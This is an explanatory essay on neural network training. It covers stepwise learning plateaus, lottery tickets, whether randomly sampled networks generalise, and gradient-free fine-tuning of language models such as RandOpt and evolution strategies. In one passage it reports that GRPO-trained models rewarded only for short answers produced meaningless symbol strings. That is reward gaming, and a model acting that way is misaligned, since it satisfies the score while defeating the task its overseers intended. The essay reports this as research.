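When a network finds terms one at a time, its loss can have long plateaus separated by sudden drops. The network uvx shows this behavior when u and v both start small. The derivatives of the loss with respect to u and v are both zero at u = v = 0, so training starts near a saddle point, a flat spot that has a downhill direction.

Suppose a network has two such pairs of weights for two independent inputs, and the correct products are 2 and 0.5. All four weights start at 0.001, and the step size is 0.01. The first product stays below a tenth of its target for about 300 steps, then passes nine-tenths about 110 steps later. The loss then barely changes until the second product starts to grow quickly, reaching half its target at about step 1,300. In the kernel regime, both errors would start shrinking immediately. *Silent Alignment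 in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) shows that, in networks without nonlinear steps, the wait grows only logarithmically as the starting weights shrink. Making the weights a thousand times smaller in this example would therefore only about double the wait.

*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) extends this picture to other network designs. Their hidden units can be neurons, image filters or attention heads, the parts of a language model that combine information from different words. Two units with identical weights receive identical updates and stay identical, so a wide network can behave exactly like a narrower one. During each plateau, the network is close to the best solution of a narrower network, or at least to a point where that narrower network would stop learning. It then gains one effective unit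 and the loss drops. The network computes more complex functions as training goes on, but this pattern depends on the starting weights and the data, and the same designs can also learn smoothly.

*Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) describes training in two-layer networks as an algorithm with two alternating steps. During a plateau, the active neurons are settled, and each dormant neuron slowly turns towards the direction that would best reduce the remaining error. The first one to grow large enough becomes active. All the active neurons then adjust together, the loss drops, and the cycle repeats with the error that remains. The algorithm predicts the timing and size of the drops in several kinds of network, including ones that learn modular addition, but the proof that it matches gradient descent covers only a very simple kind.

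The way neurons develop during training is closer to a search than anything in the update rule is. Many neurons develop in parallel as candidates, and the network ends up using the one that grows fastest, much as a greedy search adds the best available piece at each stage. However, training does not list the candidates or test them separately, and their directions change as they grow.

It is unclear how far this applies to large networks. *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (2026) cites stepwise loss curves in several kinds of image network, depending on the scale of the starting weights or the amount of feature learning. Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026) found in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* that the noise in SGD doesn't fundamentally change the stages in deep networks without nonlinear steps. Bantzis, Simon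 and Jacot (2026) proved in *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* that the best route away from the first saddle favours simple weight patterns in the deeper layers of ordinary networks. But *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) lists a proof for all of training, especially in deeper networks, as an open problem. Simon and colleagues likewise say that each solvable model captures part of feature learning and that no unified framework has emerged.

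### Does training pick out a lucky subnetwork?

Another view is that training is a form of selection. A large random network contains a vast number of subnetworks, and one of them might already be good at the task. Training would then strengthen that subnetwork and suppress the rest, so it would be a search through existing candidates.

The idea comes from Frankle and Carbin's *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2018). They trained a network, removed the weights that ended up smallest, reset the remaining weights to their original random values, and trained the smaller network alone. It could match the full network's accuracy in a similar number of steps. They called such a subnetwork a winning ticket.

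Later work found subnetworks that perform well with untrained weights. *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019) describes an experiment by Zhou and colleagues that reached 65.4 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 by choosing which random weights to keep, without changing their values. *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Malach, Yehudai and colleagues, 2020) proves that a wide enough random network with twice the depth of a target network contains a subnetwork that computes nearly the same function as the target. Later proofs need much less extra width, according to *A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2024).

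These results show that good subnetworks exist, but not that ordinary training finds them. The forum writer johnswentworth argues in *Updating the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2021) that removing weights changes what the remaining neurons compute. A neuron that detects dogs after the removal may have responded to nothing in particular before it, so gradient descent had no useful signal to strengthen. If a network had many connections of different strengths between every pair of neurons, we could obtain almost any circuit by deleting some of them, but it would be odd to say the circuit was already working. Malach and colleagues' own comparison supports this. If we can remove only whole neurons, a random two-layer network does about as well as the best classifier built on fixed random features. Removing individual connections makes the network more powerful, but choosing which ones to remove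 is a kind of training.

In a small example from *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space* (2026), experimenters trained a network, removed the smallest 75 per cent of its weights, and reset the rest to their starting values. The reduced network was 85.6 per cent accurate before retraining and 96.3 per cent accurate after. The starting values of the remaining weights already gave most of the final accuracy, but the experimenters had used the first round of training to choose those weights.

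A network doesn't have just one winning ticket. In *How many winning tickets are there in one DNN?*, Grosse and Backes (2020) trained a network repeatedly from the same starting weights and got a different ticket each time, with no more overlap than expected by chance. For larger image networks, Frankle's thesis, *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, traces tickets back to an early point in training, so some training has already shaped them.

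Evidence is mixed on whether the original random values matter. Frankle found that tickets depend on both those values and the pattern of connections. *Bayesian Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) reports that in two image networks, new random values did about as well as the originals if each layer kept the same share of its weights, but a small vision transformer lost more accuracy. In *Sparse Training from Random Initialization*, Adnan, Jain and colleagues (2025) found that a pattern of connections works much better with new starting weights if we first reorder it to match how the new network trains. This suggests that tickets work because the pattern fits the starting weights, not because the random weights contain a finished circuit.

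johnswentworth proposes a version that avoids the problem with removal: the tickets are all the functions that a network can reach by adding up its starting derivatives, and training picks one that fits. This is the kernel regime under another name. It makes selection a fair description there, but a commenter on the post, interstice, pointed out that it can't explain feature learning, because in that regime the individual neurons go on computing the same functions.

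### Where "curve fitting" is literally true

In the kernel regime, training is literally curve fitting, because the features exist before training and the data determine only their coefficients. We can use the kernel to work out which patterns the network will learn first and what it will predict between examples. Real networks can come close to this regime. Simon and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning, the further training of a finished language model on a narrower task, is nearly linear in the weights. *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) reports a result consistent with this, that in reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, adjusting a random 1 per cent of a model's weights worked as well as adjusting them all. A language model may therefore build most of its features in its first, long round of training and mainly reuse them in later ones.

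During that first round, training is still fitting in the sense that it lowers a loss on examples. But calling it function fitting leaves out that the data also shape the features, that learning one feature can make the next easier to find, and that the scale of the starting weights can change the result. When training changes the features, an engineer who knows only the formula and the examples can't work out what the network will do on new inputs, as they could with the kernel if the features were fixed.

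## Would networks picked at random generalise as well?

Guess and check draws weights at random until a network fits the training data. If the networks it finds handle new inputs as well as networks trained by gradient descent, then generalisation comes from the formula and the data, and gradient descent is only a faster way to sample a network that fits. "Search" would then describe the outcome of training well, because any unbiased procedure that stops at a fitting network would give much the same result. If the random networks do worse, gradient descent adds an inductive bias.

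The volume hypothesis predicts that networks picked at random from those that fit the training data would generalise about as well as trained ones. It claims that, among weight settings that fit the data, those that generalise well have far more volume than those that don't, where the volume of a set is the probability that a random draw lands in it.

### The map from weights to functions

Some functions are produced by many more weight settings than others. For a single neuron with two inputs, each 0 or 1, we can count the settings. The neuron computes w<sub>1</sub>x<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>x<sub>2</sub> + b and outputs 1 if the result is above zero, and 0 otherwise. If w<sub>1</sub>, w<sub>2</sub> and b can each be −1, 0 or 1, there are 27 settings and 16 possible functions of two such inputs.

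| Function | Settings that give it |
|---|---|
| Always 0 | 12 |
| Always 1 | 4 |
| Eleven others, such as "both inputs are 1" | 1 each |
| The remaining three, including XOR | 0 |

Suppose the training data show an output of 0 for the inputs 00 and 11. Four functions fit: "always 0", a function that returns 1 only for 01, another that returns 1 only for 10, and XOR, which returns 1 for both. Of the neuron's settings, 12, 1, 1 and 0 produce these functions respectively, so guess and check returns "always 0" 12 times out of 14. The data don't favour any of the four, so this strong preference comes from the map from weights to functions. Whether it leads to the right function depends on the task, and it can't if the right function is XOR, because no setting of this neuron produces XOR.

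Larger networks with randomly drawn weights also produce some functions more often than others. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) summarises the evidence. Valle-Pérez and colleagues reported in 2019 that the probability of drawing a function varies by orders of magnitude and falls roughly exponentially with the length of the function's description. If each extra bit of description halves the probability, a function that needs 20 more bits is about a million times less likely. This simplicity bias exists before any training. Mingard and colleagues found a similar decay in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023). When they pushed networks into a chaotic regime, where small changes in the input cause large changes in the output, the bias weakened and the networks generalised worse, which is some evidence that the bias helps to cause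 good generalisation.

Mingard and colleagues argued in 2021 that SGD finds each function about as often as random sampling would. Peleg and Hein object in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (2024) that the approximation behind this argument needs infinitely wide layers and so doesn't apply to practical networks.

### How many guesses, and how many examples?

If a random draw gives the correct function with probability p, guess and check needs about 1/p draws on average to find it. In the table, "always 0" takes 2.25 draws and "both inputs are 1" takes 27.

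The number of training examples needed grows much more slowly than the number of guesses. A function that is wrong on at least 10 per cent of inputs fits n random examples with probability at most 0.9<sup>n</sup>. If p is the chance of drawing the correct function, guess and check makes at most about 1/p draws on average, because it stops no later than when it draws that function. The expected number of bad functions that fit all the examples is therefore at most about 0.9<sup>n</sup>/p. Keeping this below 0.05 takes 160 examples if p is one in a million, and 291 if p is one in a million million. The second case allows a million times as many guesses but needs less than twice as many examples, because the number of examples depends on log(1/p). Pakman and colleagues trace this argument to work by Berchenko and by Buzaglo and colleagues. The argument explains how a network with far more weights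 than examples can generalise without gradient descent, as long as the map gives the correct function enough volume.

### Two digits and a handful of examples

In *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, Huang and colleagues (2020) trained an image network with eleven gradient methods and two methods that use no gradients. All thirteen produced networks that generalised far better than a linear model. This suggested that the choice of method mattered less than many researchers thought. However, even the two methods without gradients improved the weights step by step.

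In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) guessed the weights of LeNet, a small image network with over 10,000 weights. They drew each weight uniformly at random between −1 and 1, and repeated this until the network correctly separated the training images into two classes. The training sets held between 2 and 32 images. The random networks did much better on test images than linear models and about as well as networks trained by SGD, even though some settings of the weights fit the training images perfectly and get all 10,000 test images wrong.

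The match with SGD depended on how Chiang and colleagues compared the networks. They rescaled the weights, grouped the networks by training loss, and compared accuracy within each group. In a talk about the work, they acknowledged that SGD does much better without this grouping, because most of the guessed networks have higher losses.

Peleg and Hein found a further problem, which is that SGD's accuracy depends on the scale of its starting weights. They made 2,000 networks with each method, using 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. When SGD also started from weights between −1 and 1, it averaged 83.6 per cent accuracy on new images, against 82.8 per cent for guess and check. With a standard, smaller scale for the starting weights, SGD reached 96.3 per cent, while guess and check stayed about the same.

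The scale of the weights doesn't affect guess and check, because multiplying a layer's weights by a positive number multiplies both outputs, and the larger one stays larger. It affects SGD because the loss depends on how far the correct digit's output leads the other. For a lead of m, the loss is log(1 + e<sup>−m</sup>), and the size of its slope is 1/(1 + e<sup>m</sup>), which is about 0.48 for a lead of 0.1 and about 0.00005 for a lead of 10. Large weights produce large leads, so training nearly stops once every training image is classified correctly, even if some are close to the boundary between the classes. With smaller weights, SGD keeps moving the boundary away from the training images, which gives a wider margin for new ones.

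Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks that guess and check had found. These already fitted the data perfectly, yet in almost all cases further training improved their accuracy on new images. SGD moved them from typical settings that fit the data to unusually good ones, which the volume hypothesis doesn't predict. Widening the networks improved SGD's results but left those of guess and check about the same. Adding layers made guess and check's results worse and didn't help SGD, so Peleg and Hein attribute the effect of depth to the network's design and the effect of width to SGD.

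These results come from training sets of at most 32 images. A function with random outputs would fit 32 two-class examples about once in four billion (2<sup>32</sup>) tries. With ten classes, the odds are one in 10<sup>32</sup>. The number of tries still rises exponentially for real networks, even though they are not random functions, so guessing and checking is infeasible for much larger training sets.

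### Counting networks without listing them

Physicists use a guided random walk to estimate how many arrangements of atoms have a given energy, because they can't list them all. The logarithm of such a number is an entropy. Ge Zhang (2022), in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, used this technique on a small network that had to separate points on a spiral. Among settings that fitted the training points, those that filled the most volume had very high test accuracy.

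*High-entropy advantage in neural networks' generalizability* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extended this to four tasks. At low training loss, the settings that filled the most volume generally did better on test data than networks trained by SGD and similar methods, so random sampling would have matched or beaten training. The advantage was larger in narrow networks. Pakman and colleagues suggest that these results differ from Peleg and Hein's because Yang's team used more data.

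To test this, Pakman and colleagues used networks in which every weight is either −1 or +1. Their base model has 75,958 weights, which makes 2<sup>75,958</sup> possible networks, a number with over 22,000 digits. They sorted the networks into boxes by two scores, the number of training images classified correctly and the number of test images classified correctly. They wanted to know which of the boxes with a perfect training score held the most networks. The Wang–Landau algorithm estimates the relative sizes of the boxes by walking from network to network:

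1. Flip a few randomly chosen weights, usually between three and nine, to get a candidate network.
2. Score the candidate on the training and test images to find its box.
3. Divide the current size estimate for the old box by the estimate for the new one. Move to the candidate with that probability, or with certainty if the result is above 1.
4. Multiply the estimate for the box where the walk now stands by a factor f, which starts at about 2.72.

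Once the walk has visited all the boxes about equally often, the program replaces f by its square root, resets the visit counts and continues. It stops when f is almost exactly 1.

Suppose one box holds a thousand times as many networks as another. An unguided walk would spend a thousand times as long in the larger box. In the guided walk, each visit to the larger box raises its estimated size and makes it harder to enter. The walk visits both boxes equally only when the larger box's estimate is about a thousand times the other's, which matches the ratio of their actual sizes.

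Even this method was slow. Pakman and colleagues counted only networks with at most five training errors and a test accuracy within a ten-point range around the most common value. They split that range among several walks, which could swap networks where their ranges overlapped. The longest run still took 27 days. Among the networks that fitted the training data perfectly, the number at each test accuracy fell steeply on both sides of a peak, so one picked at random would almost certainly score close to that peak.

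### Does more data close the gap?

The next table gives Pakman and colleagues' test accuracies, in per cent, on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Random guessing among the ten digits would score 10. The last two columns give gradient descent's lead, first in a network with an extra layer and then in one with a wider hidden layer.

| Training images | Random, base model | Gradient descent, base model | Gap, base | Gap, deeper | Gap, wider |
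|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5 | 58.7 | 30.2 | 25.7 | 28.6 |
| 300 | 66.6 | 83.2 | 16.6 | 8.3 | 15.4 |
| 600 | 75.0 | 88.5 | 13.5 | 12.6 | 11.9 |

The gap shrank between 30 and 600 images in every model, but it didn't close. In the deeper model it grew again between 300 and 600 images, but this may be noise, because gradient descent's accuracy there varied by four to six points between runs. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, the gaps fell steadily to between 5.4 and 11.5 points. When Pakman and colleagues trained with small batches instead of the full training set, the gap rose slightly between 300 and 600 images in three of the six combinations of model and dataset.

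Whether random sampling catches up with gradient descent as the data grows depends on the measure. The random base model achieved 38 per cent of gradient descent's improvement over chance with 30 digits and 83 per cent with 600. But it made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 digits and 2.2 times as many with 600. On clothing, that ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. Gradient descent with 300 images beat random sampling with 600 in all six cases.

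Pakman and colleagues conclude that the bias of gradient descent matters most when data are scarce, and that the network's design matters more as data accumulate. This fits their results, but the amount of data may not explain the whole conflict with Yang's team. The two teams also used different networks and different kinds of weights, either of which could matter. Width may also matter, because in one of Yang's examples the advantage of random sampling disappeared once the networks were wide enough.

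The two methods could produce equally accurate networks and still not be interchangeable. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) compares networks that learned arithmetic with remainders, some sampled by volume and others trained with AdamW, a common variant of gradient descent. Both generalised well at first. After they also memorised some noisy examples, the sampled networks kept about 95 per cent accuracy on the original task, while the trained ones dropped to about 75 per cent.

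Pakman and colleagues also criticise the volume hypothesis as an explanation. Whether a setting generalises well depends on the test inputs and their correct outputs, which the training set doesn't determine. In the 27-setting example, the 12 settings that compute "always 0" generalise perfectly if that is the right answer and badly if the right answer is XOR, although their volume is the same in both cases. The simplicity bias can be defined without reference to a test, so Pakman and colleagues treat it as more basic. The volume hypothesis then follows for tasks whose answers are simple in the way the network favours.

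### A proof for wide networks and another for deep ones

In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) avoid the computation that sampling requires by proving theorems about a simpler model called matrix factorisation. A program has to recover a table of numbers from incomplete information, and it represents the table as a product of weight matrices, which act like the layers of a network. The correct table has low rank, meaning that every row is a combination of the same few patterns. In a table of rank one, every row is a multiple of the same row, so if the first row is 1, 2 and the second row starts with 3, the second row's missing number has to be 6.

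Alexander and colleagues prove that guess and check gets worse as the matrices get wider, until it does no better than a single random draw that ignores the data. Each number in the product is a sum of many random terms, and these sums become independent of each other as the width grows. A random table with 1, 2 and 3 in the right places can then have any number in the fourth. Gradient descent from small starting weights still recovers the table, at least in the two-layer linear case, which an earlier proof covers. So the volume hypothesis is false for these wide models.

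Depth has the opposite effect. Multiplying many random matrices stretches some directions more than others, and after enough multiplications a single direction dominates. Almost every random product is close to rank one, so a product that fits the known numbers also gets the missing ones nearly right. Guess and check therefore approaches perfect generalisation as depth grows. In experiments with five-by-five tables and 15 measurements, its generalisation improved with depth and got worse with width, as the theorems predict.

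The theorems need strong assumptions. The depth result holds only for tables of rank one, without nonlinear steps and with rescaled weights. The width result excludes the common nonlinear step that turns negative values into zero, and it fixes in advance how closely the table must fit the data. The width result also may not carry over to image classifiers. Each column of the table is a separate input that has nothing in common with the others, so a wide random network treats the inputs independently. Two pictures of a 7, however, overlap, and a wide random network tends to give them similar outputs. That may be why extra width did not harm random networks in Peleg and Hein's experiments and slightly helped them in those of Pakman and colleagues.

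### Measuring the space around a trained network

No one could find a language model by drawing random weights and testing them. Pythia 31M is a small language model with about 31 million weights. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) estimate that a random draw would produce a network with nearly the same predictions once in 10<sup>360,000,000</sup> tries.

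Scherlis and Belrose start from the trained weights, move away in a random direction and record how far they can go before the predictions change noticeably. They repeat this in many directions and use the distances to estimate the volume of the surrounding region, which they call the local volume. Random directions tend to miss the few in which the region extends furthest, so the simplest estimate is almost always far too low. They correct for this by favouring directions in which the loss is flat, but they say it is still unclear how close the corrected estimate is to the true volume.

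These odds don't refute the volume hypothesis, because networks that fit the same text but generalise badly might be rarer still. The amount of data the odds imply may also be feasible. The natural logarithm of 10<sup>360,000,000</sup> is about 830 million, so the earlier formula would put the number of examples in the billions, and language models train on more words than that.

Scherlis and Belrose trained one image network normally and "poisoned" another by rewarding it for mistakes on a separate set of images. Both fitted the ordinary training images, but the poisoned one generalised worse and ended up with a smaller local volume. This agrees with the hypothesis, although the poisoned network had the larger volume for much of training. Scherlis and Belrose reject the strongest version of the hypothesis, in which training picks each fitting setting with a probability exactly proportional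 to its volume. They find it more plausible that the volume of a whole region determines how often training ends there.

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (Fan, Sandlund and Ko, 2025) used similar measurements to study the effect of data. A network trained on all 60,000 MNIST images also fits any 600 of them, so weights that generalise very well exist even for the small training set. But the region around those weights is much smaller than the region around a network trained on the 600 images alone, and training on the small set never reaches it. Adding data shrinks nearly all the regions, but those around networks that generalise poorly shrink faster. This could explain why random sampling improves so much with more data. But the measurements cover only the surroundings of one network at a time, and many small regions could together be larger than one large region. Fan and colleagues suggest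 this may be why two of their tasks, including arithmetic with remainders, didn't follow the pattern.

### What small networks can show about large ones

Random networks can distinguish a 0 from a 7 more than 80 per cent of the time, so generalisation doesn't require gradient descent. SGD reaches 96.3 per cent on the same task, so volume doesn't account for everything training achieves. These small experiments are enough to refute sweeping claims, but they don't show how large the gap between random networks and SGD would be in a model with billions of weights.

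Pakman and colleagues measured three sizes of training set, the largest a hundredth of MNIST. With more data, the gaps they found between random and trained networks could keep shrinking to zero or level off at a few points. The role of network size is also unclear. Extra width helped random sampling in one set of experiments, had no effect in another and made it fail in matrix factorisation. Large models differ from these small ones in width, depth and data all at once.

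Binary weights are also difficult to train, because gradient descent can't change them by small amounts. Pakman and colleagues used a workaround called BinaryConnect, which adjusts ordinary weights and rounds them to −1 or +1 whenever the network computes an output. A better way of training binary networks might widen the gap. Ordinary networks, unlike binary ones, can also change the scale of their weights, which made a difference of nearly 13 points to SGD in Peleg and Hein's experiment.

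Large language models rarely fit their training text perfectly, so a fair test would have to accept any network below some loss, and the result could depend on where we set that threshold. Making random changes to a finished model is much easier than guessing one from scratch, because training has already found the right region of weight space. Scherlis and Belrose propose testing this more directly by estimating the volume of starting weights from which training leads to a given behaviour. This volume is almost exactly the probability that SGD produces that behaviour, and researchers could compare it with the probability that a randomly drawn network behaves the same way.

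## Can random guessing or evolution replace gradients in large models?

Companies usually build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, gradient descent trains the network to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents. In post-training, companies adjust the network for particular tasks, often by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for producing correct answers. Methods that use no gradients now compete with reinforcement learning in post-training, but they are still far behind gradient descent in pretraining.

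### Guessing near a finished model

Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, tested a method they call RandOpt, which is guess and check around a pretrained model:

1. Make up to 5,000 copies of the model and add a small random number to every weight of each copy.
2. Score each copy on 200 training questions.
3. Keep the 50 copies with the best scores.
4. Put each new question to all 50 copies and return the most common answer.

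The copies don't depend on each other, so many machines can test them at the same time. A run with 2,000 copies took 3.2 minutes on a cluster of 200 processors.

Whether this works depends on what Gan and Isola call the solution density, the probability that a random change raises the model's score by at least a margin m:

density(m) = P(score after the change ≥ score before it + m)

If one guess in 100 is good, 5,000 guesses should include about 50 good ones, but if only one in a million is good, the chance of finding any is about 0.5%.

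Gan and Isola made 500 randomly changed copies of each of several models from the same family, and measured density as the share of copies that did at least as well as the original. As the models grew from 0.5 billion to 32 billion weights, the density rose from 0 to 64 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and from 8 to 60 per cent on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. Gan and Isola describe good settings near a small model as needles in a haystack, and those near a large model as a thicket. Most copies were specialists, which did better on some tasks and worse on others.

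RandOpt needs a pretrained network. When Gan and Isola applied it to networks with no pretraining, accuracy stayed near zero at every size. They found the same dependence on pretraining in a small network that predicts how a curve continues. Before pretraining, random changes to the weights hardly affected its predictions. After pretraining on a mixture of lines and waves, the changes made it continue a curve in many different ways, some of which matched a new straight line well. After pretraining on lines alone, it already predicted lines almost perfectly, so random guessing brought no further improvement.

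The next table compares RandOpt with PPO and GRPO, two reinforcement learning methods that use gradients. GRPO samples several answers to each question and makes the better-than-average ones more likely. The figures are percentages correct for OLMo 3, a model with 7 billion weights. All three methods used the same amount of training computation.

| Task | Original model | PPO | GRPO | RandOpt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
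| Countdown | 64.8 | 69.0 | 68.5 | 85.0 |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 82.9 | 88.4 | 87.0 | 89.5 |
| Competition maths (MATH-500) | 60.6 | 63.1 | 63.5 | 73.7 |
| Short Python programs | 65.9 | 67.7 | 70.8 | 75.1 |
| Putting a story in order | 64.0 | 64.7 | 65.8 | 64.5 |
| Classifying chemical reactions | 27.2 | 40.2 | 51.0 | 43.0 |

The comparison gives RandOpt an advantage, because it votes over 50 answers to each question while PPO and GRPO get one. When Gan and Isola let the other methods vote too, PPO and GRPO rose to about 79 per cent on Countdown, which closes much of the gap. Using gradient descent to train a single model on the copies' answers avoids having to run 50 copies for each question. For a model with 1.5 billion weights, the vote raised accuracy on school maths from 58.8 to 76.4 per cent, and the single model trained this way reached 74.9 per cent.

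Some of the improvement is also superficial. In one test on school maths, 19.0 percentage points of the improvement came from questions that the original model had solved but answered in the wrong format, and another 12.3 points came from questions it had got wrong.

### Does the randomness have to be in the weights?

In *Rethinking Neural Thickets without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) ran Gan and Isola's code on OLMo 3 and got similar gains. They then limited the random changes to smaller and smaller parts of the network. On Countdown, in a slightly different set-up, the original model scored 66.6 per cent and RandOpt 90.8. Randomly changing a single component of the first layer recovered at least 85 per cent of this gain.

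Finally, Dufour and colleagues left all the weights unchanged and instead added a random number, called a bias, to the model's score for each token, which is a word or part of a word. A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and in these tests it picked the token with the highest score. For example, if the scores for "so" and "but" are 2.0 and 1.8, biases of −0.2 and +0.3 change them to 1.8 and 2.1, and the model writes "but" instead of "so". Each copy of the model keeps the same biases for every step of every answer. The rest of the procedure is the same as in RandOpt.

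With 1,000 guesses each, random biases raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 63.3 to 81.3 per cent, and random weight changes raised it to 74.7 per cent. This gap overstates the difference between the methods, because weight changes reached 80.7 per cent with 5,000 guesses. In a closer comparison, with equal numbers of guesses and Gan and Isola's settings, the two methods were statistically indistinguishable in 22 of 28 combinations of model and task. Biases did better in three and worse in three, and none of the three in which they did worse involved a reasoning task.

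Voting alone explains much of the gain in strong models. Dufour and colleagues sampled 50 answers from the unmodified model and took the most common one. This scored 92.1 per cent on Countdown, compared with 91.7 for RandOpt with 5,000 guesses. Gan and Isola reported only 66.8 per cent for the same kind of vote on the same model, perhaps because they sampled the answers differently. In weaker models, choosing the best copies before voting helps because many of the unfiltered answers are bad.

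The selected copies were not much better than the others. On Countdown, the best copy beat the original by 11 points on the 200 questions used to select it, but by only 2.4 points on new questions. Copies from the top 50 averaged 69.7 per cent on new questions, while randomly chosen copies averaged 69.4. The directions of the 50 best changes were also no more alike than random directions.

An "expert" at the chemistry task may have little skill in chemistry. Both kinds of random change raised the scores of two smaller models from about 7 per cent to exactly 31.9 per cent, the same score as a program that always names the most common type of reaction.

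Dufour and colleagues also used a linear approximation, like the one that holds in the kernel regime, to predict how the weight changes affect the token scores. It correctly predicted 89.7 per cent of the cases in which a weight change made the model prefer a different token. This suggests that random weight changes at this scale act mostly by shifting preferences between tokens, which the biases do directly.

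These results make RandOpt's success much weaker evidence that experts lie nearby in weight space. A model with fixed weights can make the same gains through varied answers, filtering and voting. The high solution density doesn't prove that experts lie nearby either, because a copy counts as a success whether it reasons better or only formats its answers better.

The gains are real, and there may be useful structure near the pretrained weights. Dufour and colleagues tested language models only up to 7 billion weights, while the density was highest at 32 billion. Their objection also applies less well to methods that produce one improved model without voting.

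### Evolution with thirty copies

Evolution strategies make random changes to copies of a model and merge all the changes into one update. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used them to fine-tune every weight of seven language models with 0.5 billion to 8 billion weights. Each step used only 30 copies, whereas earlier work often used 10,000 or more on networks a thousand times smaller.

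Evolution strategies raised accuracy on Countdown by an average of 36.4 points, compared with 17.9 for PPO and about 21 for GRPO. They raised the smallest model's accuracy from 0.1 to 14.4 per cent, while it stayed below 1 per cent with PPO and GRPO. In most cases, they also matched the final accuracy of reinforcement learning with less than a fifth as many scored answers.

Qiu and colleagues also rewarded a model for short answers, without checking that the answers were right. Models trained with GRPO sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols unless the researchers added a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Models trained with evolution strategies didn't do this in their runs. Their explanation, for which they had no direct evidence, is that evolution strategies improve the average score over a neighbourhood of weights, so a trick that stops working after a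 small change in the weights adds little to that average.

The large lead of evolution strategies over GRPO may depend on the model and the settings. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, fine-tuned a newer model with 4 billion weights and found the two methods much closer. On Countdown, GRPO reached 74.5 per cent and evolution strategies 75.1 after 100 steps. After 300 steps, evolution strategies led by 1.5 to 5.2 points on all four tasks.

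### Equal accuracy, very different weights

Hoy and colleagues then trained the model on the four tasks in turn and measured how far its weights had moved. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared weight changes. Evolution strategies moved the weights 87 to 107 times as far as GRPO did, in a direction almost at right angles to GRPO's. GRPO left about 88 per cent of the weights practically unchanged, while evolution strategies changed nearly all of them.

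Although the two solutions are far apart, Hoy and colleagues found no loss barrier, or ridge of bad settings, between them. They mixed the two sets of weights in different proportions, which gives points on the straight line between the solutions. Accuracy didn't drop in the middle, as it would have if there were a barrier.

A random walk explains these findings. Most directions in parameter space have almost no effect on the score for a given task. Along these flat directions, you can't tell from a copy's score whether its random change was useful, so the update is an average of noise. Averaging doesn't cancel the noise completely, and what remains builds up from step to step.

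Hoy and colleagues used 30 copies and a step size of 0.00075, so this drift moves a typical weight by about 0.00075/√30, or 0.00014, per step. Random steps partly cancel, so 100 of them move the weight √100 = 10 times as far, or 0.0014. Over 4 billion weights, the total distance is 0.0014 × √4,000,000,000, or about 87 when calculated with unrounded values. The next table gives the same calculation for all four tasks, with 100 steps of evolution strategies for each.

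| Tasks completed | Random-walk prediction | Evolution strategies, measured | GRPO, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.6 | 87.3 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 122.5 | 122.8 | 1.15 |
| 3 | 150.0 | 150.0 | 1.65 |
| 4 | 173.2 | 173.0 | 1.84 |

Almost all the movement is therefore noise, but the model still learns. Suppose a task depends on one weight, which has to move by 1, and a million other weights have no effect. Gradient descent moves only the weight that matters. Evolution strategies also move it by 1, but they randomly move each of the others by about 0.1. The total distance is then √(1 + 1,000,000 × 0.01), or about 100, compared with 1 for gradient descent. The cosine of the angle between the two updates is only about 0.01. On the straight line between the two solutions, only the irrelevant weights change, so the loss stays the same.

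Weights that don't matter for Countdown may matter for other tasks. After training on all four tasks, accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, had fallen from 77.5 to 73.8 per cent with evolution strategies and risen to 78.3 per cent with GRPO. Hoy and colleagues also measured how much training on one task changed the model's answers on the other three. On average, this change was 53 per cent as large as the change on the trained task with evolution strategies and 23 per cent as large with GRPO, though it varied widely between runs. On a test of following instructions, however, evolution strategies gained 2.2 points and GRPO lost 1.3.

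Qiu and colleagues had found that evolution strategies changed the model's answers less than GRPO did when the only training goal was short answers. Hoy and colleagues saw a similar pattern on Countdown, the task they trained first, so the extra drift may be mainly a problem when one model has to learn several tasks. More steps made the problem worse, and with 300 steps per task, the model lost much of what it had learned on earlier tasks.

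### Why so few copies are enough

By the square-root rule for random directions, an update from 30 copies of a model with 4 billion weights should have an alignment with the gradient of about √(30/4,000,000,000), or 0.00009. The update can still be useful because its usefulness depends on the intrinsic dimension of the task, not the number of weights. If only 1,000 directions affect the score, the alignment among them is about √(30/1,000), or 0.17, however many flat directions there are.

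The intrinsic dimension is probably low after pretraining because fine-tuning can mainly reuse features the network already has. Gan and Isola cite an experiment by Morris and colleagues in which a language model learned to solve maths problems through changes to just 13 parameters. Qiu and colleagues offer low dimension only as a possible reason for their success with 30 copies.

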